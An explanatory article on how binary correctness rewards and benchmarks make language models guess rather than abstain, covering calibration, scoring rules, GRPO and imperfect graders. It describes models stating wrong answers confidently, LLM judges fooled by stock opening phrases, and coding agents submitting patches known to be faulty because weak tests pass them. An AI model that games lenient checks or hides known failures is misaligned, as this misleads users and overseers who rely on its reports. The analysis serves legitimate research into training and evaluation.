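# Why right-or-wrong rewards make language models guess: binary correctness as an improper scoring rule

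## Right-or-wrong rewards, abstention and calibration

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. One explanation is how developers score the models. A common training reward, and most of the public tests that rank models, give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

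When a language model is asked for a private person's birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, it can state a date without qualification, give a date and say how doubtful it is, or abstain (decline to answer). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

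Under right-or-wrong scoring, an abstention always earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any answer with some chance of being correct earns more on average. Training or ranking models by such a score therefore favours the ones that guess. A guess at someone's birthday has only a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the advantage adds up over thousands of test questions.

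### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first is pretraining. The model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program called an optimiser then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. After enough passages, the model can continue almost any text convincingly. But the sentences in the collection aren't labelled true or false, and one person's birthday can't be predicted from other people's. Given the opening "She was born on", a pretrained model produces a date because dates are what usually follow those words.

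Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole answers. The model answers each question several times, and the answers differ because it picks each word at random according to its probabilities. A checker gives each answer a reward, and the optimiser makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model with one such algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a "high" reward is one above the average for the same question.

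The binary correctness reward, or right-or-wrong reward, is 1 for a final answer that a checker judges correct and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on questions whose answers can be checked by a program or against a reference solution, usually uses this reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) defines the RLVR reward the same way and notes that it does not explicitly reward abstention.

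Suppose a model answers the birthday question eight times, giving seven different dates and one "I don't know", and one of the dates happens to be right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average reward is 0.125. The correct date scores 0.875 above the average, so training makes it more likely. The other seven responses all score 0.125 below the average, so training discourages the abstention as much as each of the six wrong dates. If none of the dates is right, all eight responses score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

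This reward is usually used for mathematics, programming and factual questions, because a checker can grade the answers quickly. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, using a program to test whether the model's answer was equivalent to the reference answer. In separate runs, they used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, and the answer had to match the reference exactly. Code is graded by whether it passes a set of tests, as in SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software problems from GitHub. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that SWE-bench gives a faulty patch the same grade as a response that admits uncertainty.

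The checker can be wrong. Many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This makes a bluff somewhat more likely to earn a point than to be correct.

The same scoring rule also has different effects as a training reward and as a benchmark. A reward changes the model's parameters directly, while a benchmark result only influences which models and methods developers keep. Damani and colleagues write mainly about rewards, and Kalai and colleagues mainly about benchmarks. Evidence about rewards may not apply to benchmarks, or vice versa.

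### Success probability, stated confidence and abstention

The argument depends on the success probability, p, which is the probability that the checker will judge the model's answer correct, given the information the model has. Any date the model names is either right or wrong, so p reflects the limits of the model's information, as Damani and colleagues note in a footnote. With no information about a person's birthday, p for any date is 1/365, or about 0.3%. If the model had learned that the person was born in autumn, p for an autumn date would rise to about 1/91, or 1.1%.

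Stated confidence, q, is the number between 0 and 1 that the model reports as its chance of being right. q need not equal p. For example, a model can write "95% sure" next to a date it has no evidence for.

The probability a model gives to the words of its answer, which users normally never see, can also be a good guide to whether the answer is right when a pretrained model answers multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted in a preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show that before reinforcement learning the probabilities on the letters A to D agreed well with how often those letters were right. The probability is a poor guide after a long chain of reasoning. Damani and colleagues found that it was too high in that case, because the model had typically settled on an answer before writing it down as the final one.

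A model that can abstain has three possible results on each question: right, wrong or abstained. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini therefore scores two points higher on accuracy. But on the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right about 46% of the time and o4-mini about 24%.

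### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The standard example is a weather forecaster, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Under Dawid's 1982 requirement, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

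Suppose that a model answers ten questions, five with a stated confidence of 90% and five with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The model is overconfident in both groups. Each group holds half of the answers, so the average gap is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), here 0.15, where 0 is best. A real model reports many different confidence values, so researchers first sort them into bins (Damani and colleagues use ten) and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

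A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, because six of the ten are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and a lower one in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a model that always states 60%.

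Neither number measures how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues show this for calibration error with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the largest calibration error possible.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function that scores a reported probability once the outcome is known. The idea grew out of a practical problem in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often ended up "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they expected because it scored better. His remedy, now known as the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does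 not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version also adds the squared difference for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure.)

Brier's worked example has ten occasions, with rain on three of them. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart, and so gives the same forecast every time, does best with 30%, which scores 0.21 in the modern version of his score. A constant 20% scores 0.22, and a constant 0% scores 0.30. The real forecasts in his table, which separated wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, score about 0.095.

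A scoring rule is proper if the true probability is always among the best reports in expectation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty. For a single event such as rain, write S(q, p) for the expected penalty of reporting q when the true probability is p. Their condition is then

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q.

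The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so only the honest report is optimal. The Brier score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the inequality because they treat the score as a reward, but the meaning is the same.

One can easily break the condition by accident. Suppose the weather service drops the square and uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty. With a 30% chance of rain, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for the honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 0%. The forecaster does better by exaggerating, so the rule is improper. Or suppose the penalty is 1 point when the forecast falls on the wrong side of 50% and nothing otherwise. Then reports of 30%, 10% and 0% all have an average penalty of 0.30. The honest report does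 no worse than any other but no better than some dishonest ones, so this rule is proper but not strictly proper.

For a language model, the event is that its answer is correct, and the forecast is q. In the ten-question example, the overconfident model has a Brier score of 0.225, slightly better than the 0.24 of the model that always states 60%. Its ECE is worse, but the Brier score also rewards separating good answers from bad. Stating 80% and 40% for the two groups would have lowered its score to 0.20. The binary correctness reward does not take q as an input, so calling it an improper scoring rule requires a careful explanation of the sense in which it is one.

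### Origins of the argument

Most parts of this argument are old. Exam boards have long known that right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing, and some, including those behind the earlier American SAT and India's JEE, have deducted points for wrong answers. In pattern recognition, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may abstain, which is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) traces the cost-based model of abstention to that paper. The argument about language models took its present form in 2025. That July, Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which combines the binary correctness reward with a Brier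 score for the model's stated confidence. On 4 September, Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, released the preprint containing the birthday question. They argued that benchmarks reward guessing and proposed that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. *Nature* published their revised version under a new title on 22 April 2026. It calls such questions open rubrics and adds an experiment with four frontier models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

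## Why a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Under the binary correctness reward, an answer with probability p of being marked correct has an expected reward of p, while abstaining always earns 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward unless p = 0, in which case the two options tie.

A blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, or about 0.003. A blind guess on a four-option question gains 1/4, and a model that can rule out two of the options gains 1/2. Suppose two models know the same 60 answers on a test of 100 four-option questions. One model abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40 and scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. The OpenAI preprint makes this comparison in general terms and notes that most current benchmarks would rank the guessing model higher.

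Risk aversion doesn't change the result. Someone who bets money on a 1-in-365 chance can lose the stake, but a model that guesses wrong scores 0, the same as if it had abstained. Whatever the true answer is, guessing does at least as well as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore call guessing a dominant strategy, the game theory term for a choice that no other choice can beat.

The same arithmetic favours precise answers over vague ones. A model might have good reason to be 90% sure that someone's birthday is in autumn. If only an exact date counts as correct, "sometime in autumn" scores 0, while "30 September" has an expected reward of about 0.01, even though it is almost certainly wrong.

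### Observation 1 and its assumptions

Kalai and colleagues state the argument formally as Observation 1. Each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives each response a 0 or a 1, with a 0 for every abstention and a 1 for at least one other response. The model doesn't know the right answer, so it doesn't know which binary grader it faces. Its beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible graders. Observation 1 is that, for any such distribution, no abstention has the highest expected score.

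The proof uses the union bound, a basic fact of probability: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Here the events are "this response is correct", one for each response. Every binary grader accepts something, so the chance that at least one response is correct is 1. It follows that

Σ Pr(response r is correct) ≥ 1, summing over all responses r.

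Abstentions add nothing to this sum. If there are N other responses, at least one must have a probability of 1/N or more, because N numbers below 1/N add up to less than 1. That response has an expected score of at least 1/N, while an abstention has an expected score of 0. For a birthday, N is 365, so at least one date always has an expected score of 1/365 or more. The best guess has the lowest expected score when all N responses seem equally likely, and a higher one when some seem more likely than others.

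The OpenAI preprint itself calls this proof trivial. The assumptions deserve more attention.

Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of responses for simplicity, but little of the argument depends on this. Written answers can be arranged in one endless list, and if each had zero probability of being correct, the probabilities would sum to 0 instead of at least 1. So some answer still has a positive chance of being correct. But the guaranteed minimum of 1/N disappears, and even with a finite set that minimum can be tiny. A model that guesses a random 40-digit password gains, on average, 1 point in 10⁴⁰ tries.

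The proof also assumes that some answer other than an abstention is correct. This assumption fails for a question with a false premise, such as one that asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize (she won two). If the answer key accepts nothing, every response scores 0, so guessing ties with abstaining. The score doesn't reward pointing out the false premise either. But if the model assigns even a 10% probability to the question having an answer, the sum in the proof is at least 0.1, and the best guess again has a higher expected score than abstaining.

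The assumption that abstentions score 0 fits most benchmarks in use. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, and only one, WildBench, offers any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to mark responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So an abstention can earn some credit on WildBench, but less than a partly false answer. Guessing is the better strategy whenever the credit for abstaining is below the expected score of the best guess, and a credit of 0 is the extreme case.

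Observation 1 fails when "I don't know" is the correct answer. The Bias Benchmark for QA, a test for social prejudice, contains many such questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the answer key lists "I don't know". If the model thinks there is a 60% chance that a question is of this kind, abstaining earns 0.6 on average, while naming one of the two people at random earns 0.2.

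A right-or-wrong score can therefore favour abstention, but only on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. It doesn't reward a model for admitting a gap in its own knowledge. If a question asks for a private person's birthday, the answer key lists a date, and a model that has never seen that date scores 0 for saying "I don't know".

If every abstention earned a full point, a model that abstained on everything would get full marks. Any useful credit for abstaining therefore has to be more than 0 and less than 1, and a penalty for errors is equivalent to such partial credit. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, treats "I don't know" as always correct in its analysis of pretraining, although the same response counts as wrong in evaluation. The two treatments are compatible because the pretraining analysis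 measures how often a model produces falsehoods, and an abstention isn't one.

### Whether the model knows the rule

The OpenAI preprint assumes that the test-taker knows the grading is binary, but benchmark prompts seldom include this information. Suppose a model thinks there is an even chance that a wrong answer loses a point. If its answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. Given that belief, the model would be right to abstain on a four-option question that it can't narrow down, where p is 1/4.

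Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They gave the models the plain questions, and then the same questions with a statement that errors carried no penalty and an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, rule stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
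| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, rule stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the plain questions but almost stopped abstaining once it had the rule. Its abstentions fell by 61.7 points, while its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, which is far better than a blind guess at a birthday. The extra guesses moved GPT-5-mini from below o4-mini to above it. o4-mini hardly changed because it was already answering nearly everything.

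So a model can do worse on a right-or-wrong benchmark because it behaves as if errors were penalised. In training, this assumption about scoring matters much less, because the optimiser raises the probability of whatever received a high reward, whether or not the model represents the scoring rule.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It raises p on many questions, but as the OpenAI preprint points out, guessing still earns more than "I don't know" whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

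### Graders that make mistakes

A grader can accept a false answer or reject a true one, so p can differ from c, the chance that the answer is true. A grader's false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and its false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

p = c(1 − FN) + (1 − c)FP.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same straight-line relation between correctness and expected reward. It also reports that language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Those rates come from a known weakness of the judges, so they are a bad case rather than an average. With no false negatives, they would give the following expected rewards.

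| Chance that the answer is true | Perfect grader | FP = 35% | FP = 66.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 1/365 | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A lenient grader gives even a hopeless guess a high expected reward. On questions that have no correct answer, it breaks the tie between guessing and saying "I don't know", since a confident reply to a false premise has a decent chance of earning a point. It also reduces the advantage of knowing the answer. With a false-positive rate of 66.8%, a model that is 90% sure earns on average only 0.3 more than one with no idea.

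Strict graders make the opposite error and reject correct answers. A program that compares answers with a key may reject 12/36 when the key has 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it can't be used as FN in the formula. False negatives reduce a guess's expected reward, but they can't make it negative. Even if a checker rejected 38% of correct answers, a blind guess on a four-option question would still be worth 0.155.

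Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study when such errors ruin training. In their analysis, the outcome depends on J = 1 − FN − FP, which measures how much more likely the grader is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Training drives out wrong answers if J is above 0, though errors slow it down, and wrong answers take over if J is below 0. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell with the sign of J, as their analysis predicted.

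This result is reassuring about correct answers but doesn't cover abstentions, because the basic model includes only good and bad solutions. Suppose we add an abstention that earns 0. A correct solution earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. A grader with J well above 0 can therefore train a model to solve problems and still give every wrong solution a higher expected reward than an abstention.

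### An agent whose work is graded by tests

A coding agent that is given a bug report and the code can submit a patch or report that it couldn't fix the bug. Tests that the agent usually can't see decide the reward. Suppose the agent's patch has a 10% chance of being right, and the tests miss one faulty patch in five. Submitting the patch has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and reporting failure gets 0.

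The agent may even have evidence that the patch is bad. If its own trial run crashed on an empty file, the chance that the patch is correct is 0, but the patch can still pass if the tests never try an empty file. The agent could submit the patch with a note about the crash, but the tests only run the code, so the note doesn't change the reward. If the agent reports the crash instead of submitting the patch, it gives up whatever reward the patch would have earned.

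Judging whether code works raises a similar problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests cannot confirm that a program is correct, so a reward computed from them also accepts "correct" for every faulty program whose bugs they miss. On those programs, "correct" is certain to earn the reward, while "buggy" earns it only if the model finds a working counterexample. If either answer earns 1 point when accepted, wrongly answering "correct" has the higher expected reward unless the model is sure to find a counterexample.

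*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on an imperfect checker makes a model worse at the task. Suppose the tests accept 50% of an agent's patches and 10% of the accepted ones are faulty, so 45% of all patches are correct. After more training, the tests accept 60%, but 30% of those are faulty. The reward has risen by 10 points, but the share of correct patches has fallen to 42%. In general, correctness falls when the shift towards faulty patches removes more correct patches than the higher acceptance rate adds. The shift can also reinforce itself, because faulty patches have more influence on the update when they make up more of the accepted ones.

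A developer can't find this problem in the training log. Moya and colleagues prove that the log looks the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or partly wrong, because the reward is 1 in either case. To find the errors, someone has to check a sample of the accepted responses by other means.

It is less clear how much damage weak tests do in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs with weak test suites in which wrong solutions did not become more common on average, which is what one would expect if J was above 0. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to solutions with real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks, so the average does not show them.

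### How the incentive reaches the weights

An optimiser adjusts the model's weights a little at a time. It doesn't compare expected values and pick the larger, so the incentive to guess can affect the model only through those adjustments.

Let s be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and let x be the corresponding log-odds, or logit, so that s = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Treat p as fixed for the moment. The expected reward is s·p. The derivative of s with respect to x is s(1 − s), so the gradient of the expected reward is

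p·s(1 − s).

This is how hard training pushes the model towards attempting an answer.

| Question | p | Push when s = 0.5 | Push when s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown birthday | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 0.00003 |
| Unknown birthday, grader with FP = 35% | 0.35 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| Blind guess among four options | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Answer the model is fairly sure of | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.009 |

The push towards guessing is never negative, so this reward never moves a model towards abstaining. But the push weakens as p falls. With an accurate grader, the push from unknown birthdays is only about 1/91 of that from four-option questions. A lenient grader makes the push from birthdays stronger than that from the multiple-choice questions.

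The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the model attempts half of the questions and close to 0 when it attempts nearly all or nearly none. A model that already attempts 99% of them therefore loses its last few abstentions slowly.

Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from the birthday example earlier, in its standard version also divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Take a group of eight with two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are

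- correct: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58
- abstention: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

Abstentions and wrong answers again get the same advantage, but the six attempts have a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ +1.15, while the two abstentions have a total of −1.15. Anything the six attempts share, such as opening with a statement instead of an apology, therefore becomes more likely on balance, even though four of the six were wrong.

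Some developers give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, and *F-GRPO* (2026) lists both values as typical. This penalty makes a difference only if abstentions don't also get −1. If they do, the average in the example becomes −0.5, the standard deviation doubles, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's centring and scaling cancel any such rescaling of a two-valued reward.

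Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare successes. When four of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1. When only one of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. A lucky guess on a hard question therefore moves the weights more than a correct answer to an easier one.

Such luck is uncommon on hopeless questions. Eight random guesses at a birthday include a correct one about 2% of the time, compared with 90% for eight random guesses on a four-option question. In the other 98% of birthday groups, every answer scores 0, so the model learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing from groups in which every answer is correct.

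If a model never abstains during training, the training can neither reduce how often it abstains nor teach it to start. Rad and colleagues show that this kind of training can't create a behaviour whose starting probability is zero, because the model never samples it and there is nothing to reinforce. Their result is about correct solutions, but the same holds for "I don't know". Even if a model abstains 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no abstention, and the updates from those groups mostly shift probability between different answers.

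### From training questions to new ones

On a question the model has practised, the reward mainly makes the right answer more likely. The usual training objective shows this. Developers often penalize the model for drifting from the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over responses is from the reference model's, so a small β permits large changes.

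The best distribution for a single question is easy to find. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. So the value of a little extra probability must be the same for every response y:

R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = constant,

where R is the reward, π the trained model's probability and π_ref the reference model's. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)/Z,

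where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response has its old probability multiplied by e^(1/β)/Z. Every response that earns 0 has its old probability multiplied by 1/Z, whether it is a wrong answer or an abstention.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 45.1% | 36.6% | 18.3% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

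Wrong answers were twice as common as abstentions before training, and apart from rounding they stay twice as common at every β. Both become rarer at the same rate as right answers replace them, so the optimum contains no extra guessing on a practised question. For example, a model that has learned someone's birthday from the reward gives that birthday.

Guessing on unseen questions must therefore come from generalisation. The calculation above lets the model choose a separate distribution for each question, as if it could memorise the whole training set. Suppose instead that it can't tell a thousand four-option questions apart, and the correct letters are evenly spread. It then has to use the same distribution for all of them, so each letter's average reward is 0.25. In the formula, each letter's probability is multiplied by e^(0.25/β)/Z and the abstention's by 1/Z. With β = 0.1, the odds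 of guessing rather than abstaining go up by a factor of about 12, so a model that abstained on half of these questions would end up abstaining on about 8%. If the questions had all been about unknown birthdays, its abstention rate would have fallen only from 50% to about 49%.

A real network falls between these extremes. It memorises some questions, but it also has weights that affect its behaviour on all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov give a formula for the second effect when GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. For the choice between attempting and abstaining, the formula gives an expected push towards attempting of (n − 1)·s(1 − s)·p from a group of n responses. Since p is never negative, the expected push is never towards abstaining. The effect on another question is this push multiplied by the overlap between the two questions' gradients, which measures how much changing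 the weights for one question also changes behaviour on the other. If the overlap is positive, training on questions with a decent chance of success also raises the attempt rate on hopeless ones, where training on the hopeless questions alone would hardly have changed it.

The overlap can be large. Bottman and Oblomkov measured it for a model that judges whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on puzzles where the statement does follow moved the verdict on the other puzzles about as much as an update on those other puzzles did (a ratio of 1.03). They also trained a code-reviewing model only on faulty programs. Within 30 steps, it called none of the held-out correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. That was a single run on a small model, and it concerns verdicts on code, so it doesn't show how strongly attempts and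 abstentions are linked.

The link may also be weaker, because most of the push toward answering comes from questions with a high p, where the model often has real knowledge to draw on. If the network can detect that knowledge, training could strengthen its habit of answering when the knowledge is present and leave its abstentions on unknown birthdays mostly unchanged. The expected-value argument is equally consistent with either outcome, so only experiments can show which one training produces.

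## In what sense the reward is an improper scoring rule

A scoring rule scores a report, but the right-or-wrong reward is defined without one, so whether it is improper depends on what we count as the model's report. The report could be the confidence the model states with its answer, its choice between answering and abstaining, or the probabilities with which it samples each possible answer. The reward is improper in the textbook sense only if we count the sampling probabilities as the report.

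### A confidence stated beside the answer

Suppose the model writes an answer and a stated confidence q. Let a be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R(q, a) = a.

Since q doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states. The table shows this for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct. For comparison, the last column shows the reward minus the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues use in RLCR.

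| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, every report ties for the best expected score, including the honest one. The reward is therefore proper in a trivial sense, but not strictly proper. It also meets the definition of "proper" that Damani and colleagues use, although they present proper scoring rules as the remedy for it.

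*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that give f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. The right-or-wrong reward is the case f = 1, g = 0. The paper defines the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating q instead of p, its actual probability of being correct. This penalty is (q − p)² for the RLCR reward. It is always zero for the right-or-wrong reward, which therefore neither encourages overconfidence nor corrects it.

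The same holds for the training updates. If the model writes its confidence after its answer y, the reward no longer depends on what it writes. With π(q|y) for the probability of stating q, the average push on the stated confidence is

Σ π(q|y)·a·∇ln π(q|y) = a·∇Σ π(q|y) = a·∇1 = 0.

A single update can still change the model's confidence by chance, for instance when a lucky answer came with "95%". Confidence can also change as a side effect of other training. Suppose half of a model's responses open confidently and are right 60% of the time, while the other half open tentatively and are right 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so responses with confident openings average 0.1 above it and those with tentative openings 0.1 below. Training then makes confident openings more common because they tend to come with correct answers. Accuracy also rises, so this doesn't necessarily make the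 model overconfident.

Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the right-or-wrong reward tended to be the most overconfident of those they compared. These models stated a confidence during training, whereas Damani and colleagues asked their right-or-wrong model for one only at evaluation. The expected reward can't explain Tan and colleagues' result. Perhaps the models were already overconfident before this training.

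All of this assumes that the checker ignores hedging, so that "It could be 30 September, but I'm mostly guessing" should earn full marks if the date is right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward as giving 0 to a response that "expresses uncertainty", which could cover a hedged answer as well as an abstention. A program that compares only the final answer with a key can't mistake a hedged answer for an abstention, but a language model that reads the whole reply can. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that under the grading template used for SimpleQA, the grader judges from a reply's content whether it is an abstention, and the model doesn't have to have declared one.

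A grader that treats hedged answers as abstentions changes the incentive by rewarding overstated confidence. Suppose it accepts a correct answer only if the stated confidence is above 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being correct then scores 0 if it reports 30% and 0.3 on average if it reports 60%, so the rule is improper.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

Even if a model never states a number, its choice to answer gives some information about its confidence. How much depends on the error penalty L. With 1 point for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive when p is above the correctness threshold t = L/(1 + L).

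Dividing all the points by 1 + L leaves the decision unchanged and gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The expected score of an answer is then p − t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this version. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. If a model maximises its expected score, the scorer can infer from its choice only whether p is above or below t.

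The right-or-wrong reward deducts nothing for an error (L = 0), so its threshold t is also 0. The scorer can infer from an answer only that p is above 0, which is true of almost any guess. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests question-answering systems that search a set of documents, deducts 4 points per error and so sets its threshold at 0.8. It calls ordinary accuracy, which has no deduction, the "degenerate case" of the same score.

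Strictly speaking, the right-or-wrong reward is proper here too, if answering means only that p, the model's probability of being correct, is above 0. A model with p = 0.3 then reports truthfully by answering. But the reward is improper for a user who wants an answer to mean something stronger, such as "I'm at least 75% sure". The truthful response at p = 0.3 is then to abstain, which earns 0, while the misleading answer earns 0.3 on average.

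### Scoring rules as mixtures of thresholds

A stated confidence can settle the choice at every threshold at once. For any threshold t, a simple rule can keep the answer if q is at least t and replace it with an abstention otherwise. The resulting threshold score is

s_t(q, a) = a − t if q ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives expected scores for an answer with p = 0.3 at four thresholds.

| Stated confidence | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | Total |
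|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

A false report lowers the model's score only if a threshold lies between the report and the model's true confidence. If the model states 90%, it loses points at 0.5 and 0.75, where it should have abstained. If it states 10%, it misses the 0.05 it could have earned at 0.25. A report of 40% would not lower the score, because none of the four thresholds lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

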